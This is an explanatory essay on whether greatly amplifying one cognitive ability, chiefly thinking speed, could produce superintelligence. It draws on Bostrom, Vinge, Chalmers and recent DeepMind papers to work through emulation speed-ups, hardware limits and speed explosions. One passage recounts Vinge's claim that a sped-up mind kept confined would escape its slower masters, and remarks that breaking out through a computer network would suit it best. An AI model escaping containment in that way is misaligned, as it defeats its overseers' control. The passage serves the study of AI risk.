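# Could Amplifying One Cognitive Ability Produce Superintelligence?

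## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A superintelligence is an intellect, natural or artificial, that greatly exceeds human performance across virtually all domains of interest. Writers often describe one by taking a familiar mind and greatly increasing one of its abilities, such as a person who thinks much faster, a computer that holds far more in memory, or a program that looks many more moves ahead. If one mental ability rose far beyond the human level while the others stayed the same, the result might be a superintelligence, or it might be a mind with one extraordinary talent and its other limits unchanged.

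A person who thought a million times faster but was otherwise unchanged would have the same knowledge, memory and habits of reasoning, and her hands would move no faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a mind at this speed in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces. His example was an emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. He estimated that it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (A millionth of a thousand years is a little under nine hours.) No ordinary person could keep up with the faster thinker, but she could have had any of the same thoughts at her old speed, given a long enough life. It is therefore unclear whether her mind would be greater or only faster.

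### Definitions of superintelligence

Most later definitions of superintelligence descend from the statistician I. J. Good's description, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), of a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers treats this as the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion".

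Bostrom's wording has varied. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compares a superintelligence with the best human brains in practically every field, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social ...", a sentence that TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in full in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term. His 2014 book uses the phrase "virtually all domains of interest". But the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes a looser phrase of Bostrom's, which requires only outperforming the best minds across "many very general cognitive domains". The person who thinks a million times faster could meet the loose definition and fail the strict one. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Wilks doubted that a superfast teacher or diplomat would be a great success. If he is right, that would count against the fast thinker under the 1998 definition, which includes social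 skills.

Bostrom also described three forms that a superintelligence could take, and the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki has an entry on each:

- A speed superintelligence, according to Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence, according to Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.
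- A quality superintelligence, according to Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, likens this to the gap between people and other animals.

By these definitions the fast thinker is already a speed superintelligence, but this does little to answer the question, because the definition of the speed form includes no test of breadth, and the writer Vernor Vinge gave the same kind of mind the more modest name "weak superhumanity". Wilks objected that speed alone cannot be sufficient, because fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. He is right about calculators, which have only speed, but the fast thinker also has all the abilities of an ordinary adult.

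The collective form has its own difficulty, because its threshold rises as existing systems improve. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant remarked that humanity as a whole is already superintelligent relative to any individual, and that Wal-Mart and South Korea have more generality than any living person. Whether an amplified mind counts as superintelligent therefore depends on whether it is compared with one clever person or a large organisation.

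### Google DeepMind's bar

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. It uses "ASI" for a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper compares an ASI with an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The limit on technology helps to keep the experts from building an ASI and handing it the problem. People with unlimited means could always do that, and then no system would ever count as better than people.

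Counting only thinking time, the fast thinker passes this test and meets its deadline. Over the decade, 10,000 experts put in 100,000 years of work, and 99,000 experts put in 990,000. At a million times normal speed, she gets through the smaller amount in about five weeks and the larger in just under a year. But this count leaves out much of what makes the group formidable. The experts know different things, check one another's mistakes and can run thousands of experiments at once, while she has one person's education and one pair of hands.

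This bar is high even by the standards of the field. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system that reached only expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. A system that falls short of their bar could still meet Good's, which compares a machine with individuals.

### What a faculty is

A faculty, in the sense that the question needs, is one cognitive ability that can vary on its own, such as thinking speed, memory or planning. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, use the same word for the ten items in their taxonomy of human cognition. Eight are basic:

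- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it
- executive functions, which include planning, inhibition and cognitive flexibility

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the eight at once.

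Processing speed is not on the list, although thought experiments amplify it more often than any other ability. Burnell and colleagues left it off because a system's speed depends on its hardware and network connection as well as its thinking strategies. They recommend measuring speed alongside every faculty instead.

A list like this does not show that its items can vary separately. The list by Burnell and colleagues was built for testing AI systems, and it sorts abilities by what a system accomplishes, without specifying how. Two abilities can have separate names and tests but run on the same machinery, in which case nobody could amplify one without changing the other. Burnell and colleagues write that the basic faculties "interact, overlap, work together, and build on one another". It is hard to say, for example, what a vastly greater ability to learn would mean in a mind whose memory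 stayed the same size.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* illustrated this with working memory, the small store that holds information while a mind is using it. If the mind compares every item in the store with every other, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so going from five items to nine about triples it, from 25 to 81. If the mind instead tries the items in every possible order, the same change increases the number of orders about 3,000 times, from 120 to 362,880. On that model, a slightly larger working memory is useless without an enormously faster processor. The model is a guess, and the commenter offered no data for it, but in any architecture of this kind it would be impossible to increase working memory with all else equal.

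Dependence between capacities can also make amplification more effective. If one capacity rises as another rises, which Chalmers calls tracking, then amplifying the second also raises the first.

### What more computing power can raise

Some abilities are much easier to amplify than others, at least in machines. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power.

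| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in and producing information at ever higher rates; language models can already take in several books in seconds |
| Internal processing speed | Faster thinking, through quicker sequential steps or more steps in parallel |
| Working memory and memorisation | A far larger working store, and the capacity to memorise large parts of the internet |
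| Substrate independence | Moving to a different or better computer, possibly while running |
| Lossless replication | Exact copies, memories included, which people can back up, pause and restart |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Copies that pool what each has learned |

None of the six is an improvement in reasoning, planning or judgement of other people. More hardware directly increases speed, storage and the number of copies, but whether it also leads to those improvements is a separate question.

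Genewein and colleagues report N. Lawrence's view that people form deep models and abstractions because they can take in and give out so little information relative to how much they process. A machine that could take in and give out far more might never need such abstractions, and so might never acquire them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem to handle human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough. Lawrence's argument applies mainly to minds that develop with this greater capacity from the start, since an adult who gained it later would already have her abstractions.

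### Savant systems and jagged profiles

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) uses "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a protein-folding predictor. Its diagrams compare a savant with a superintelligence across 20 hypothetical domains. The savant outperforms the human in two and the superintelligence does so in all but three, so even in these diagrams "virtually all" allows a few exceptions.

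The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the word more narrowly. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), her savant systems combine superhuman skill in some areas with deficits that a normal adult would not have. Her examples were chatbots of the ChatGPT and Llama 2 generation, which far exceeded people at some things but had trouble counting.

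AI researchers call such an uneven pattern a jagged profile. Burnell and colleagues propose to draw a profile of each system by finding the percentage of a representative sample of adults it outperforms on each faculty. This works well for finding weaknesses but reveals little about the size of a strength, since a memory slightly better than the best in the sample and one a million times larger would both score 100 per cent.

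The person who thinks a million times faster has no deficits relative to other people, so she is not a savant in Schneider's sense. She better fits another of Sotos's diagrams, which shows a human working with a savant machine. Together they are at least at human level in every domain and far above it in two. Amplifying one faculty produces this kind of profile if nothing else improves with it. How close the profile comes to superintelligence depends on how many domains the faculty improves. Faster thinking would plausibly help in a great many domains, whereas a perfect memory for telephone numbers would help in very few.

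### Whether one number can rank minds

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that classifying intelligence as subhuman, human-level or superhuman wrongly assumes that minds can be ranked along a single line. They argue that the "human-level" standard shifts, since people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. They also argue that it is vague. To score a mind, one would have to divide cognition into types of task and give each a weight, and for every model that gives an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible model gives a very different score. Their third objection is that the standard favors what humans happen to do well.

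Their deeper objection is that the number may not measure any single thing. They see little reason to treat picking out objects in a cluttered room and solving verbal puzzles as parts of one ability. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and because there are countless kinds of goals and environments, it has countless dimensions. AI systems are therefore likely to be "strange intelligences", superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, in combinations not found in people. They think the uneven systems Schneider describes are much more likely than a general superintelligence.

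On the other side stands a definition that does yield one number. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent by its average performance over all computable environments, and Genewein and colleagues, who include both men, use the measure to give their talk of AGI and ASI some formal grounding. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V is the reward that the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Two agents always have scores that one can compare in principle, though nobody can compute them exactly.

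This answers the objection that no single scale exists, but only partly answers the objection that any scale is arbitrary. Weighting by simplicity is a choice, and the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Genewein and colleagues also say they do not use the score literally, and mention restricting it to tasks of human interest, which brings back the problem of choosing and weighting tasks. The measure is also odd for the present question because, in the standard set-up, the environment waits for the agent to take its turn, so a mind that gives the same answers a million times sooner gets exactly the same score. Speed helps only where time is short enough that more thinking would change the answer.

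The dispute matters less for a clear superintelligence than for a doubtful one. A mind that outperforms people at everything ranks above them however we weight the abilities, so Good's definition doesn't need a single overall scale. But amplifying one faculty tends to produce a mind that is better than people at some things and worse at others, and whether it ranks above them depends on the weighting. Even the meaning of "virtually all domains" depends on how finely we divide them, because arithmetic can count as one domain or a hundred.

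### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether amplifying one ability could produce superintelligence may want to know whether the amplified mind would itself be superintelligent. The definitions above apply directly to this question, which concerns the mind's profile of abilities.

A second question is whether such a mind would transform the world anyway. Sotos argues that the harm a mind can do depends on what it is connected to. Stalin was not superintelligent, but with the Soviet security apparatus he could kill a million people in two years, which he could not have done in Switzerland. A brilliant intellect with no way to communicate or act would do nothing. Sotos is writing about danger, but the same reasoning applies to benefits. *Superintelligence 5* similarly observes that cheap, perfect copies of people with their skills intact would be transformative even if no copy were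 cleverer than the original.

An amplified mind might also build a superintelligence without being one. Bostrom thought that each of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology for the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. Wilks found this odd, pointing out that faster processing has not by itself improved the quality of AI. The improvements came from better theories and algorithms and from larger capacity. But his evidence is about processors, and running a processor faster does not make it search for better algorithms. A researcher who thought faster could use the extra time to search for them, and her success would depend on how much progress in AI is limited by thinking rather than by experiments and machines.

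## A human mind run a million times faster

An emulated person is the purest case of amplified speed. If the computer simulating her brain runs faster, she has the same thoughts sooner. At a million times the normal rate, one second outside lasts eleven and a half days for her, and an eight-hour working day lasts 913 years. Even with ordinary time for sleep and holidays, she could do 913 years' worth of work in that day.

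Bostrom's passage in *On the potential of superfast minds* starts with a smaller speed-up of 10,000 times. At that rate, he wrote, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate is about right, since four hours would give the emulation four and a half years of working time. He also imagined a friend who drops a teacup, which the emulation watches sinking towards the carpet "over the course of several hours". This overestimates the time, because a cup falls one metre in a little under half a second, which would be about 75 minutes for the emulation.

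| Event outside | Ordinary duration | At 10,000 times | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network delay | 100 milliseconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| Teacup falling one metre | 0.45 seconds | 75 minutes | 5 days |
| Long spoken sentence | 10 seconds | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Working day | 8 hours | 9 years | 913 years |

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes how a mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience light as travelling 300 metres per subjective second, roughly the speed of a jetliner. The essay also compares a bullet's apparent speed to a commuter's, but a bullet travelling at 1,000 metres a second would seem to move only a millimetre a second. To get an answer from a computer 3,000 kilometres away, the mind would have to wait at least 20 milliseconds, which it would experience as about five and a half hours.

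*Superintelligence 5* mentions two remedies from Bostrom's chapter, which are to make the fast mind very tiny or to make it virtual. A virtual world that kept pace with her would need an enormous flow of data, and without it she would have little beyond her thoughts and notes. According to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), human senses gather about a billion bits a second, while a person's overall throughput is only about 10 bits a second. At a million times the speed, her output would be about 10 million bits a second, which a home internet connection could carry, but full human senses would need a million billion bits a second.

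### Weak superhumanity

Vinge (1993) introduced the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, while arguing that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. *Technological Singularity* asks readers to imagine being confined at home, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over a period of years, as the prisoner experiences time. Five such years would last less than three minutes for the masters. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, and Vinge thought the difference was profound, using a sped-up dog's mind to illustrate it.

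The prisoner has time to plan. Carrying out the plan is harder if it depends on people, because a five-minute talk with a guard would feel to her like nine and a half years. Breaking out through a computer network would suit her much better.

Vinge also guessed that such a mind would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks of outside time would be about 57,000 years for the fast thinker. But in the same essay he wrote that a mind that stays at the same capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years. The fast thinker would live through 3,000 years in about 26 hours. Vinge offered no evidence for either figure, and nobody has any. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, which the fast thinker would live through in 64 minutes.

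### Centuries of solitary thought

Brains tire after a few hours of work and begin to decay after a few decades, but microprocessors do neither. Bostrom makes this comparison in a book passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. An emulation would run on microprocessors, but an accurate copy of a brain would also tire, and engineers would have to find and correct the processes responsible.

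Memory is a harder problem. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, and he says it's unclear whether anyone fills the available space in a lifetime. If the fast thinker took 50 years to accumulate her first billion bits and continued at the same rate, 913 years would add another 18 billion. Unless her brain has room for that much, she will forget old things as she learns new ones, and only her notes will accumulate after the first century or two. Her working memory also still holds only four or five items, so an argument that requires holding fifty things in mind at once is no easier for her than for anyone else.

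She might also get bored. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky listed common anxieties about endless life, including the worry that people would have to remove their own resistance to repetition to enjoy a thousand years of carving table legs. He hoped to put such anxieties to rest, but he was writing about a good life rather than a productive one, and a researcher could be content even after running out of ideas.

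Fixed habits might cause that. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind need not lack the variety of a group, since a single system could try varied approaches at different times. This works for approaches that one person can think of, but people in a group bring different approaches without anyone having to think of them all. It is also hard to see how one person would notice an assumption that she has held for 600 years and that nobody around her disputes.

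Because she is software, other people could fix some of these problems. They could pause her whenever she has to wait for an answer, which would remove most of her loneliness and lose only idle time. They could run copies of her at the same speed to keep her company, although the copies would start with all her opinions. They could also save her state when she is thinking well and restore it whenever her thinking becomes stale.

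Suppose they let her work for two subjective years, which takes about a minute, then restore the saved state and give it her notes. About 456 such terms fit into a working day. If each term produces one book of 100,000 words, which takes about seven hours to read, the last version of her starts with 455 books. Reading them all would take a year and a half of full-time work, leaving her six months to add anything. She could write summaries, as human scholars do, but she could never grasp an idea that takes more than two years to understand. Copying her memories directly would avoid the problem, but Bostrom expected that first-generation emulations could not exchange memories easily, because they would have no standard format for them.

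Engineers might instead enlarge her memory or add neurons to part of her cortex. Bostrom considers such changes far easier to try in software than in a living brain. These changes might well work, but they would amplify more than her speed.

### From neurons to processors

Living neurons are hard to speed up much, so any large speed-up would have to come from different hardware. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian explains that doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signals only about 40 per cent faster. By that rule, doubling the speed takes four times the energy, and the brain already uses 20 per cent of the body's resting calories.

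Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at two billion cycles a second. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports a much smaller speed-up than that comparison suggests, because it allows 1,000 transistor operations in a row for every neural spike. *Scales*, a chapter on how fast emulated people could run, allows 10,000 cycles but uses the fastest known circuits instead of ordinary processors.

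| Comparison | Brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate and clock rate (AI Impacts) | 200 per second | 2 billion per second | 10 million |
| Signal speed (AI Impacts) | 120 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 2.5 million |
| One spike and 1,000 operations in a row (If Anyone Builds It) | 100 per second | 1 million per second | 10,000 |
| One neuron's reaction and 10,000 of the fastest cycles (*Scales*) | 20 milliseconds | 15 nanoseconds | About 1 million |

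A neuron combines signals from perhaps a thousand others before it fires, so the ratio of ten million would be a speed-up in thinking only if a processor did all that work in a single cycle. The lower two rows allow for this work. They differ mainly because the circuits in *Scales* switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. On a two-gigahertz processor, 10,000 cycles take five microseconds, which reduces the speed-up from a million to 4,000.

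If Anyone Builds It presents its 10,000-fold speed-up as an illustration of what physics permits, not a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would need. The figure covers the information that a spike carries but not the computation that decides whether to spike, for which the site acknowledges that scientists have no agreed figure. The site argues that this decision would probably not require well over a thousand steps in series, since biology does most of its work in parallel. If it did require 9,000 more steps in series, the speed-up would be 1,000-fold.

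Doubts about the complexity of neurons have a limited effect on this argument because they concern the total amount of computation an emulation needs. Dettmers (2015) objected to popular estimates of the brain's power because connections between neurons process information themselves, and neurons that do not fire still learn. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where one minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power and another conjectured that they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Extra computation that can run in parallel makes an emulation more expensive but not slower. Only longer chains of steps that depend on one another would slow it down.

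Such an emulation would still be expensive. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on an online forum, estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second on 20 watts, and that an H100, then Nvidia's latest machine-learning chip, performs about as many on 700 watts. According to *Scales*, the cost of an emulation should grow roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range. So a million-fold emulation would need about a million H100s and 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station.

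All of that hardware would also have to fit into a small space. If a signal crosses a brain and returns within 10 milliseconds, it must do so within 10 nanoseconds when the brain runs a million times faster. Light travels three metres in that time, so the machine could be at most a metre and a half across. Nobody can cool a million of these chips in a sphere of that size. Even hardware as efficient as the brain would release 20 megawatts there. The million-fold estimate in *Scales* assumes cheap energy and cooling, and this condition looks harder to meet than the one about circuit speed.

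### Clock speed and thinking speed

Current AI systems do not think anything like a million times faster than people, even though they run on gigahertz chips. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why. On Nvidia's A100 chip, a single read from the nearest cache takes about 30 clock cycles, and a read from the next one takes 200 to 350. Because of these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 cycles. A multiplication large enough to use the chip fully takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large language model has around 100 layers with at least two such multiplications each, and each layer must wait for the previous one to finish. Each token, a word or piece of a word, therefore takes about 20 milliseconds, so the model produces about 50 a second.

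One commenter on the post estimates that 50 tokens a second is perhaps 20 words a second, compared with one word a second for a fast typist. People speak at two or three words a second and read at about four, so the model writes around eight times as fast as a person talks and five times as fast as a person reads. The same chips can serve many conversations at once, but this doesn't speed up any one of them.

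The limit of 50 depends partly on economics. If a model did each of its 200 multiplications in the minimum 4.5 microseconds, it would produce about 1,100 tokens a second. Large matrices take longer, but operators can give up some efficiency or quality for speed. Later chips and models can also be faster than the ones these figures describe.

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of an emulation's speed on such hardware. The fastest synapses pass a signal in about a millisecond, according to an article in Nautilus. If the emulation updated every neuron once per simulated millisecond and each update took one matrix multiplication, it would run 10 times as fast as a brain if the multiplications were large, and about 220 times as fast if they were the smallest. Emulating a real brain would surely take more than one multiplication per update.

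None of this refutes If Anyone Builds It, whose claim is about purpose-built circuits. An AI chip engineer argued in a comment on the post that such circuits are feasible. He estimated that a network the size of GPT-3 could run one to two million times faster than a brain if each of its 175 billion connections had its own multiplier. It would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The reply was that a single chip for a much larger network could cover two square kilometres, and that light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second, which would limit the advantage over a brain to a factor of around 300. The engineer proposed using thousands of small chips with optical links instead, but he conceded that operators would earn more from slower machines that share their hardware.

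I find a 10,000-fold speedup credible as a physical possibility but a poor guide to what anyone is about to build. *If Anyone Builds It* also points out that computers generally become much faster than people at a calculation soon after people learn to program it. That is true of arithmetic, where the discussion puts the advantage at ten or more orders of magnitude. For writing text, the advantage is a little over one order of magnitude, so we can't infer much about computers' advantage in thought from their advantage in arithmetic.

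### The speed explosion

If fast minds can design faster computers, they may not stay at any particular speed for long. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of engineers' work, and that machines as capable as the engineers take over. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the same amount of work takes one year, then six months, then three. Chalmers calls this the speed explosion and quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. The intervals add up to a finite total:

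2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After n doublings, the machines run 2^n times as fast as at the start, and 4/2^n years remain. They pass a million-fold speed-up about two minutes before the end, and the next doubling takes one minute.

Chalmers traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, although the model in question increases the number of researchers and not the speed of any one of them. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

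dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, machines included, relative to its starting size, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A so that the original community alone would double x every four years. The community then becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold delays that point by only about 17 years.

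Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science are usually a sign that the equations are breaking down, and that his critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. His confidence in technologies not yet discovered was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

Yudkowsky's version also assumes that every part of the design cycle speeds up with the designers. When he defended the idea on a mailing list, Hanson (1996) objected in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that computer power is not smartness and that doubling every two subjective years needed a more detailed argument. Another member replied the same day (1996) that once machines match human intelligence, advances in speed alone will be enough. That answers the first objection but not the second, because a factory does not run faster when the people who designed its products think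 faster.

Suppose that making and installing each new generation of chips takes three months, however fast the designers think. Yudkowsky's schedule allows exactly three months for the next doubling once the machines are eight times faster than at the start, which leaves no time for design. If three months are added to every cycle, twenty doublings take nine years instead of four, and after that speed doubles about every three months. Growth would still be extremely fast, but speed would no longer become infinite within a finite time.

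The other limits matter at higher speeds. Parallel hardware can speed up an emulation only until the longest chain of dependent steps limits it, which might happen at several thousand times human speed at ordinary clock rates. Clock rates have not been rising. Bostrom gave two gigahertz for a modern processor in 2014, and the A100 and H100 run at 1.4 and 1.8 gigahertz. Delays in reaching memory are also part of the reason that a gigahertz chip produces text so slowly. Leitl (1996), in the same discussion as Hanson, complained that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, though he also wrongly thought that computing power was already levelling off. Chalmers says that relativity, quantum mechanics and finite energy rule out an infinite speed, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

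Yudkowsky soon gave up the scenario as a forecast. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he described it as an illustration of positive feedback and agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still called it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed. He now considers everything he wrote in or before 2002 obsolete, according to his website.

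### Why speed might not count as intelligence

Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a mind that becomes faster and changes in no other relevant way has not become more intelligent. He also points out that a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, with each generation of machines faster than the last but no more intelligent, and that the reverse could happen too. His most extreme example combines the two. Every generation takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. By the twentieth generation the machines are a million times faster and nearly seven times as intelligent, assuming that intelligence has a scale on which such multiplication makes sense.

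He assumes this independence for simplicity and does not argue for it at length. It fits his definition of superintelligence, which requires a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The gap between people and mice is clearly not a matter of speed. But elsewhere in the paper he proposes to measure intelligence by behaviour alone, meaning a system's physical outputs, and how soon a system produces an output is part of its behaviour. Speed would therefore seem to count by that test. It does not count on Legg and Hutter's measure, because the environment does not change until the agent answers.

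Speed and intelligence are independent only as concepts, so greater speed could still raise intelligence. During her 913 years the fast thinker could learn every branch of mathematics, practise better methods of reasoning and correct many of her mistakes. By the evening she might be the most learned person alive. Whether she would also be more intelligent depends on how much of human intelligence people can acquire through study, and how much comes from features of the brain that study cannot change, such as the size of working memory.

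## A dog's mind run a million times faster

Vinge doubted that speed could improve the quality of a mind's thinking. He asked of a sped-up dog, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" A dog sped up a million times would live through those years within a day. It would have plenty of time to practise whatever dogs can learn, but it would still have no language, no written records and the same kind of brain.

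Bostrom (1998) wrote in *FAQ* that a dog's brain, however much it is sped up, will not be equivalent to a human's. He reported that some people think a human brain, at any speed, could likewise fall short of superintelligence, but added that the line between a faster mind and a better one might not be clear-cut. The analogy assumes that people differ from a superintelligence in the same way that dogs differ from people. But if our ancestors crossed some threshold that dogs have not reached, a sped-up person might eventually arrive at ideas that a sped-up dog never would.

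Brent Allsop, replying to Bostrom on a mailing list, disputed even the claim about dogs. He argued that the molecules colliding at random on the early Earth were less intelligent than any dog, yet with enough time they produced both dogs and people. But evolution did this by changing the organisms. A simulated population of dogs that bred and competed might eventually produce something that understood physics, but it would no longer be a dog. At a million times normal speed, four billion years of evolution would take 4,000 years.

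In a short story by Bostrom (2004), researchers upload a golden retriever named Albert and raise him to human level. They first install cognitive upgrades, which take a couple of months to get working. Albert then gets more than ten years of schooling in a month on a fast computer. Speed greatly helps Albert's education, but only once the upgrades have given him the capacity to learn.

### Twenty poodles and a Turing machine

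Bostrom had earlier argued that even ordinary dogs could perform at the level of a genius. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, asked the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, whether a human or dog brain would become a superintelligence if it simply ran fast enough. His argument relied on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules:

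- With enough scrap paper, time and patience, any person of normal intelligence can carry out the steps of any Turing machine.
- By Church's thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a mechanical process can compute. Bostrom took this to include whatever a brain does.
- It would also include whatever a finite superintelligence does, so some program for a Turing machine would reproduce it.
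- A person who ran that program fast enough could therefore be a superintelligence.

Bostrom then replaced the person with twenty poodles. Trainers would spend a few months teaching them the basic operations, with coloured lights as input and a push of the paw as output. Engineers would upload the dogs' brains to a planet-sized computer and show them a virtual tape through their simulated optic nerves. The tape would contain the instructions, so the dogs would not have to remember them. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority's answer would count, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock. The program could be a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

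A million-fold speed-up would be far too small to make this simulation useful. Suppose that a dog takes one second to carry out each instruction and that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At a million times normal speed, the dogs would need 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to simulate one second of the genius's thought. The simulation would actually take even longer, because a Turing machine needs many steps to do a single piece of arithmetic.

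Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that the dogs could create a superintelligence but would not be one, because the intelligence would belong to the program. Critics of the philosopher John Searle say the same about his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. Finney also complained that Bostrom had assumed the hard part, which was the program itself. Anyone who had it could run it far better on a computer, so the interesting question was how hard it would be to write.

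Yudkowsky agreed that the program was the intelligent thing, whether a human, a dog or a robot carried out its steps. He answered Bostrom's original question by saying that a brain that runs fast enough is superintelligent if intelligence means raw computing power, but not if it means what he called "smartness". Hara Ra offered a joking variant in which dogs running back and forth represent nerve impulses, and filling their food dishes changes the strength of the connections. Those dogs would not need to learn the rules, which shows how little a dog's own mind contributes to either scheme.

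Bostrom soon conceded that only the whole system would be superintelligent, and called his message "rather silly". The same point applies to a sped-up person with scrap paper, who could carry out every step of a brilliant program without understanding any of it.

Finney had asked whether a person sped up a million times would be a superintelligence through "his own native reasoning powers". Bostrom said yes, provided that the person was motivated, that losing normal sensory contact did not drive him mad, and that someone had taught him a universal intelligence algorithm. Someone running an algorithm he was taught is no longer relying on his own reasoning, so the last condition changes Finney's question to one about what the person could build.

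### More attempts and better answers

Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, distinguished the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He argued that speeding up a mind increases only the second ability, so an uploaded dog "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia".

This is right about the dog but too strong as a general rule. A person who can tell a good solution from a bad one can get better answers by making a thousand attempts and keeping the best. The dog gains much less from more attempts, because it could not recognise a correct theory of gravity if it came across one.

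Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 1996. He defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. He compared the gap between comprehending and inventing to the gap between the problem classes P and NP in computer science. A computer can solve problems in P in a manageable number of steps, and it can check solutions to problems in NP in a manageable number of steps. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

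Speed helps with such problems, but often surprisingly little. The travelling-salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible trips. Someone who checks one trip a second without a break can check every trip through 12 cities in a year, or through 17 cities if she works a million times faster.

A better method saves about as much time as the million-fold speed-up. If she works out the shortest paths through small groups of cities and reuses them for larger groups, she needs roughly n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 17 cities that is 38 million steps, or about 14 months at one step a second, whereas checking every trip at that rate would take 330,000 years. A fast human thinker would have centuries to look for this method, but a fast dog with the same amount of time would have no idea that there was anything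 to find.

### Searching for an intelligent program

A universal mind can run any program, but it still needs to know which one to run. Bostrom thought this might be a small obstacle. He proposed that, given an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras and robot arms, a person of normal intelligence who knew some programming could learn in under a week how to make it superintelligent. He wrote that the algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and that a clever person might discover it in a few months or even an afternoon. It would be so inefficient that nobody with a real computer had any reason to look for it.

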